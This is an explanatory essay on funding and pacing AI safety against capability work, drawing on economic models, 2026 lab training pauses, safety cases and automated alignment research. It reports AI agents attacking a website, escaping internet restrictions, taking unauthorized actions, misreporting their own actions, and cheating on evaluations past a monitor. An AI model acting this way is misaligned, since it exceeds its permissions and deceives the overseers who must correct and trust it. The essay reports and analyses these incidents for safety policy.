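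This calculation allows benefits to offset harm regardless of who receives the benefits and who suffers the harm. That is harder to defend when the benefits go to customers and the harm falls on outsiders. It also assumes that the harm stops when the research is complete, which would be wrong if an early accident did permanent damage.

### How much should society spend?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) estimates how much it would be worth spending to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction. He explains that American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety policies, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year's income, since American GDP per person is about $85,000. If the danger were ten to twenty years away, people could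 spread the cost over that time by paying 5 to 10 per cent of their income each year.

That would be worthwhile only if the money removed the risk. Jones therefore lets the probability of extinction depend on spending, x:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, and α measures how effectively spending removes that share. In the main case, the risk is 1 per cent, half of it is removable, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The danger arrives once, after ten years, and people in the model place no value on future generations.

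The best policy in this case is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, or about 1.6 years' GDP in total. This spending eliminates two-thirds of the removable risk and lowers total risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. The table shows how the answer changes when Jones alters one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best annual spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% |
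| The initial risk is 0.5 per cent | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| People also value a future generation as large as the present one | 29.5% |

Because nobody knows the right values for the inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random. The initial risk ranged from 0 to 2 per cent, the removable share of that risk from none to all, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. In 65.1 per cent of the simulations, the best policy was to spend at least 1 per cent of GDP, and in 33.1 per cent it was to spend nothing. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP.

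Fewer than 2 per cent of the simulations therefore recommended spending something below 1 per cent of GDP. The model nearly always recommends either a great deal or nothing, because it compares the value of the first dollar of prevention with the value of consuming that dollar. Jones's approximate rule is that spending is worthwhile if

ξ × T × W > 1

T is the number of years before the danger arrives, and ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate. W is what people would pay to avoid the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the main case, the product of the three is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the initial risk were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the product would be 0.3 and the best policy would be to spend nothing.

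The 65.1 per cent depends on the ranges that Jones chose, so it is not the probability that such spending is justified. His range for the risk seems cautious, because its upper limit is 2 per cent, while the median AI researcher in a survey he cites put the risk at 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. Raising the limit to 10 per cent increases average spending to 20.7 per cent of GDP. His assumptions about the effectiveness of spending have much weaker support, because there is no record of money reducing the risk of extinction from AI.

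Jones also compares AI with the coronavirus pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of roughly 0.3 per cent. He accepts that there is little reason to think 4 per cent was the right amount, so the comparison shows only that a rich country can bear such a cost.

One per cent of American GDP is roughly $290 billion a year. Jones counts spending on anything that reduces the risk, so the money need not all go to research, but research could not absorb such a sum quickly. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, has far more promising ideas than people to work on them. New researchers need training, so a government that wanted to spend much more in five years would have to start increasing the budget now.

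Estimates of current work on AI safety are rough. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated that safety accounted for about 2 per cent of AI research articles published between 2017 and 2022. That figure is old and leaves out unpublished work inside companies. It also measures articles, not spending, so it can't be compared directly with Jones's percentages of GDP. Even so, total spending on AI safety is almost certainly far below 1 per cent of GDP.

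Jones's calculation has little bearing on robotaxis, which nobody expects to cause extinction. A company could use the same value of a life to help set its robotaxi safety budget, but it would also need to know how many deaths each safety measure prevents.

### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI slowed its capability work after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

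During this time OpenAI expanded its monitoring. Simple detectors now inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power. If staff receive a top-priority alert and can't rule out a real breach within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. That is a substantial amount for one safeguard, but it doesn't measure the share of OpenAI's whole budget that goes to safety.

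Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and also paused outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking skills. The company told Axios that the training pauses gave it time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. That effort began in April, before the July incidents, so it is better evidence of precaution than the pauses.

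In September OpenAI again paused the training and testing of its most capable models, after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI separately cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to continue with a task without asking the user's permission.

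On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a more systematic approach, in which developers of the most capable models would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run. Ideally, each document would be a *safety case*, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

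*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, reports that under OpenAI's guidelines, another staff member writes a "dissent report" that looks for flaws in the argument. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. Training also stops automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent safety alert in time.

These rules would allow unfinished safety work to delay capability work, which a research budget alone does not. But OpenAI's own executives hold the veto, and they also have commercial reasons to proceed. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues also find significant limitations in the safety cases drafted so far for the most capable AI systems.

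By November the company had put some of this into practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases and now trains its most capable models without live internet access, and that the new requirements slow its releases. These are the company's own statements, and outsiders cannot tell how long each release would have taken without the requirements.

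### Automated safety research

Safety research might keep up with capability research more easily if AI systems did some of the safety work. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study in which its model Claude looked for ways to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models, including deception, reward hacking and flattering users by agreeing with them.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 work on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method and tried it on a small model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the result on several safety tests, and the copies could see one another's results before trying again. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly reduced the small model's general abilities.

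The best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. They also improved results on tests Claude had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours working on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. It closed 65 per cent of the gap, while the version Anthropic released closed 72 per cent.

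Claude also did better than 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On deception, Claude's runs closed an average of 85 per cent of the gap, and the human proposals 20 per cent. But Claude's average includes only the best of more than a hundred methods from each run, while the human average includes every proposal. Anthropic reports that Claude's best method for deception did only 20 per cent better than the best human one. The human researchers also couldn't see their results and improve their methods, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

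The results suggest that AI can greatly speed up the search for solutions once somebody has built good tests. They provide less evidence about problems that nobody has noticed or can measure, and Anthropic accepts that some failures are too rare or too new to have a test. Anthropic also did not check whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks, which may reward the behaviour that the safety training removed.

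The automated researchers also sometimes tried to cheat, and a monitor found such attempts in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts (2.4 per cent). The monitor was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed tricks that the model doesn't recognise as cheating. Anthropic thinks it caught most of them, because this model still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

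### Safety work that advances capability

Research intended to make systems safer can also make them more capable in general. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) calls these gains *capability externalities*. For example, training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers made harmful replies less common, but it also made the chatbots more useful and easier to sell.

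Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to favour work that improves safety relative to capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to check whether work does this. It combines each model's results on standard capability tests into a single score, then measures how closely safety test results correlate with that score. Several popular safety tests, including tests of truthfulness and ethical knowledge, correlated strongly with capability, while some others, such as certain tests of bias, did not.

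A strong correlation between truthfulness scores and capability means that the scores will probably improve as models become more capable, even if nobody works on safety. Truthfulness is still important, but special funding for such improvements may achieve little, and a company could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

Chen and colleagues rejected methods that reduced a model's capabilities but did not check for methods that increased them. Automated researchers that can raise a model's safety scores could presumably raise its capability scores too, and Anthropic has published the software that runs them.

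These are reasons to choose safety projects carefully, not to abandon them. A detector that blocks attempts to escape from a sandbox and a rule that stops a training run after an alert both add little to what a model can do. When a project does increase capability, the effect matters less if many other people are already working on the same improvement.

### Safer systems and wider use

A company may respond to a safer system by using it more. If engineers halve the harm per mile and the company then drives three times as many miles, total harm rises by half. Similarly, a developer with better monitoring may give its agents access to more computers. OpenAI says its new requirements slow releases but also give it "greater confidence to safely move forward".

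Whether additional robotaxi miles increase total harm depends on what they replace. Total harm on the roads can fall, even as the fleet's own crashes increase, if the robotaxis replace more dangerous human drivers, but total harm may rise if they replace walking or train journeys. AI agents often do work that nobody would otherwise have done, so the harm they cause may not replace any existing harm.

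Withholding safety research would not reliably stop companies from expanding, because competition could lead them to expand with more harmful systems. Limiting scale addresses the problem more directly. California, for example, can restrict the size of a robotaxi fleet, and regulators could limit how many agents a developer runs at once until it shows that its monitoring can handle more.

### When avoiding harm is the capability

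Another objection to a separate safety programme draws on Waymo's argument that safety can't be added to a car afterwards. Improving collision avoidance is both capability and safety research, so a separate programme might duplicate work or lead other engineers to think safety is somebody else's responsibility.

This argument is largely right about crashes, because passengers and regulators both penalise them. It is less convincing about harm that does not keep the car from finishing its trip, such as blocking ambulances or passing too close to cyclists. Engineers whose managers judge them on completed trips and crash rates would have little reason to work on either problem.

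The argument also leaves out backups. Uber's second operator did not improve the test car's driving but gave other road users more protection if the software failed. A company that counts only improvements in driving will see such protection as a cost.

It therefore makes sense to combine the technical work but keep some of the responsibility separate. The same engineers can improve perception for both safety and capability, while a separate team with its own budget looks for harm to outsiders and can delay a release. The work is divided similarly for OpenAI's dissent reports, where the team that trains the model writes the safety case and someone else looks for its faults.

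### The lives that delay can cost

Delaying a system's release to make it safer can lead to more deaths if the system would already be safer than what it replaces. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a study by the research institute RAND Corporation, compares allowing self-driving cars onto the market when they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer.

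Kalra and Groves estimated road deaths in the United States under 500 sets of assumptions about how quickly self-driving cars would improve and how widely people would use them. Releasing the cars when they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver saved more lives than waiting until they were much safer, in nearly all cases over 15 years and in every case over 30. The difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 years and was often more than half a million over 30.

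For example, suppose 40,000 people die on the roads each year and self-driving cars replace a tenth of all driving. Cars that are 10 per cent safer than human drivers would save 400 lives a year, and cars that are 90 per cent safer would save 3,600. If the better cars will be ready in five years either way, waiting for them instead of using the first cars now would mean 2,000 more deaths. The number would be higher if experience on the road helped engineers improve the cars sooner.

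But an early release can also delay the better cars. If a shocking crash led the public or regulators to keep self-driving cars off the roads for a year after the better version was ready, the delay would lead to 3,600 more deaths, which is more than the early release had prevented. Cruise's crash shows that one accident can help end a company's service, although it did not stop Waymo from expanding.

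The study also concerns total deaths, which can fall while pedestrian deaths rise. Regulators would need evidence about each group before accepting a threshold of 10 per cent.

These results are a strong argument against delaying release until all safety research is finished, but a much weaker one against doing that research alongside capability research. Parallel research need not delay a car that is already safer than human drivers. The results would also support continuing the research after release, since much of the benefit comes from cars that keep improving.

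For more powerful AI systems, the harm from delay is harder to estimate. Jones notes that in his earlier work on AI, relatively large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced mortality, for example by curing diseases. But society can't learn from an extinction and improve the next system, as it can after a car crash. The calculation also depends on who accepts the risk, because some people exposed to it might not accept it in return for faster medical progress.

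### Is parallel research enough?

Safety research can run alongside capability research and still fall further behind, as Anthropic's checks on its training environments did in spring 2026. Faster capability research makes this more likely. Suppose, in the earlier example of the three schedules, that automation halves the time capability work takes, so the prototype is ready after one year and the full system after two. If studying the prototype still takes two years, the safety work finishes a year after the system is ready. A larger budget would help only if it shortened that study. In Gan's model of competing laboratories, raising the share of computing power for safety from 5 to 25 per cent still left a 53.6 per cent probability of catastrophe.

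People who want capability work to slow down see parallel safety research as necessary but not enough. Anthropic takes a similar view, writing that alignment and security must "mature faster than capabilities advance". It supports a coordinated slowdown that outsiders can verify.

One objection to a slowdown is that it would also hold back safety research, since researchers need current systems to study. OpenAI's experience in August suggests that this problem is manageable, at least for a while. When the company moved its paused work to more secure computers, it prioritized safety and alignment research. Researchers can keep studying existing models while the training of larger ones is delayed, although they can't observe faults that appear only in the larger models.

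Competition is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Thezvi suggested that Anthropic respond to OpenAI's restraint by holding back its most capable new models until about the end of the year, unless a rival caught up. This would do Anthropic relatively little harm while it was ahead, but a company that is behind is the least likely to show such restraint.

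On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before building a model above an agreed threshold, and the limits could rise as safeguards improved. The first threshold would depend on whether developers could reliably monitor what their models do.

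OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories. He also accepts that they don't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, so a company could make a model more capable without crossing the threshold. OpenAI has published its models' results, but outsiders can't verify them, and the proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

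Anthropic has also decided to delay the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, and InfoCom reports that no safety incident prompted the decision. A fixed delay gives safety researchers more time, but it can end before they have solved the problem. Anthropic set a stricter condition for the staff it reassigned to security and related work in the spring, requiring each team to meet set criteria before returning to its earlier work. Most teams had done so by early summer.
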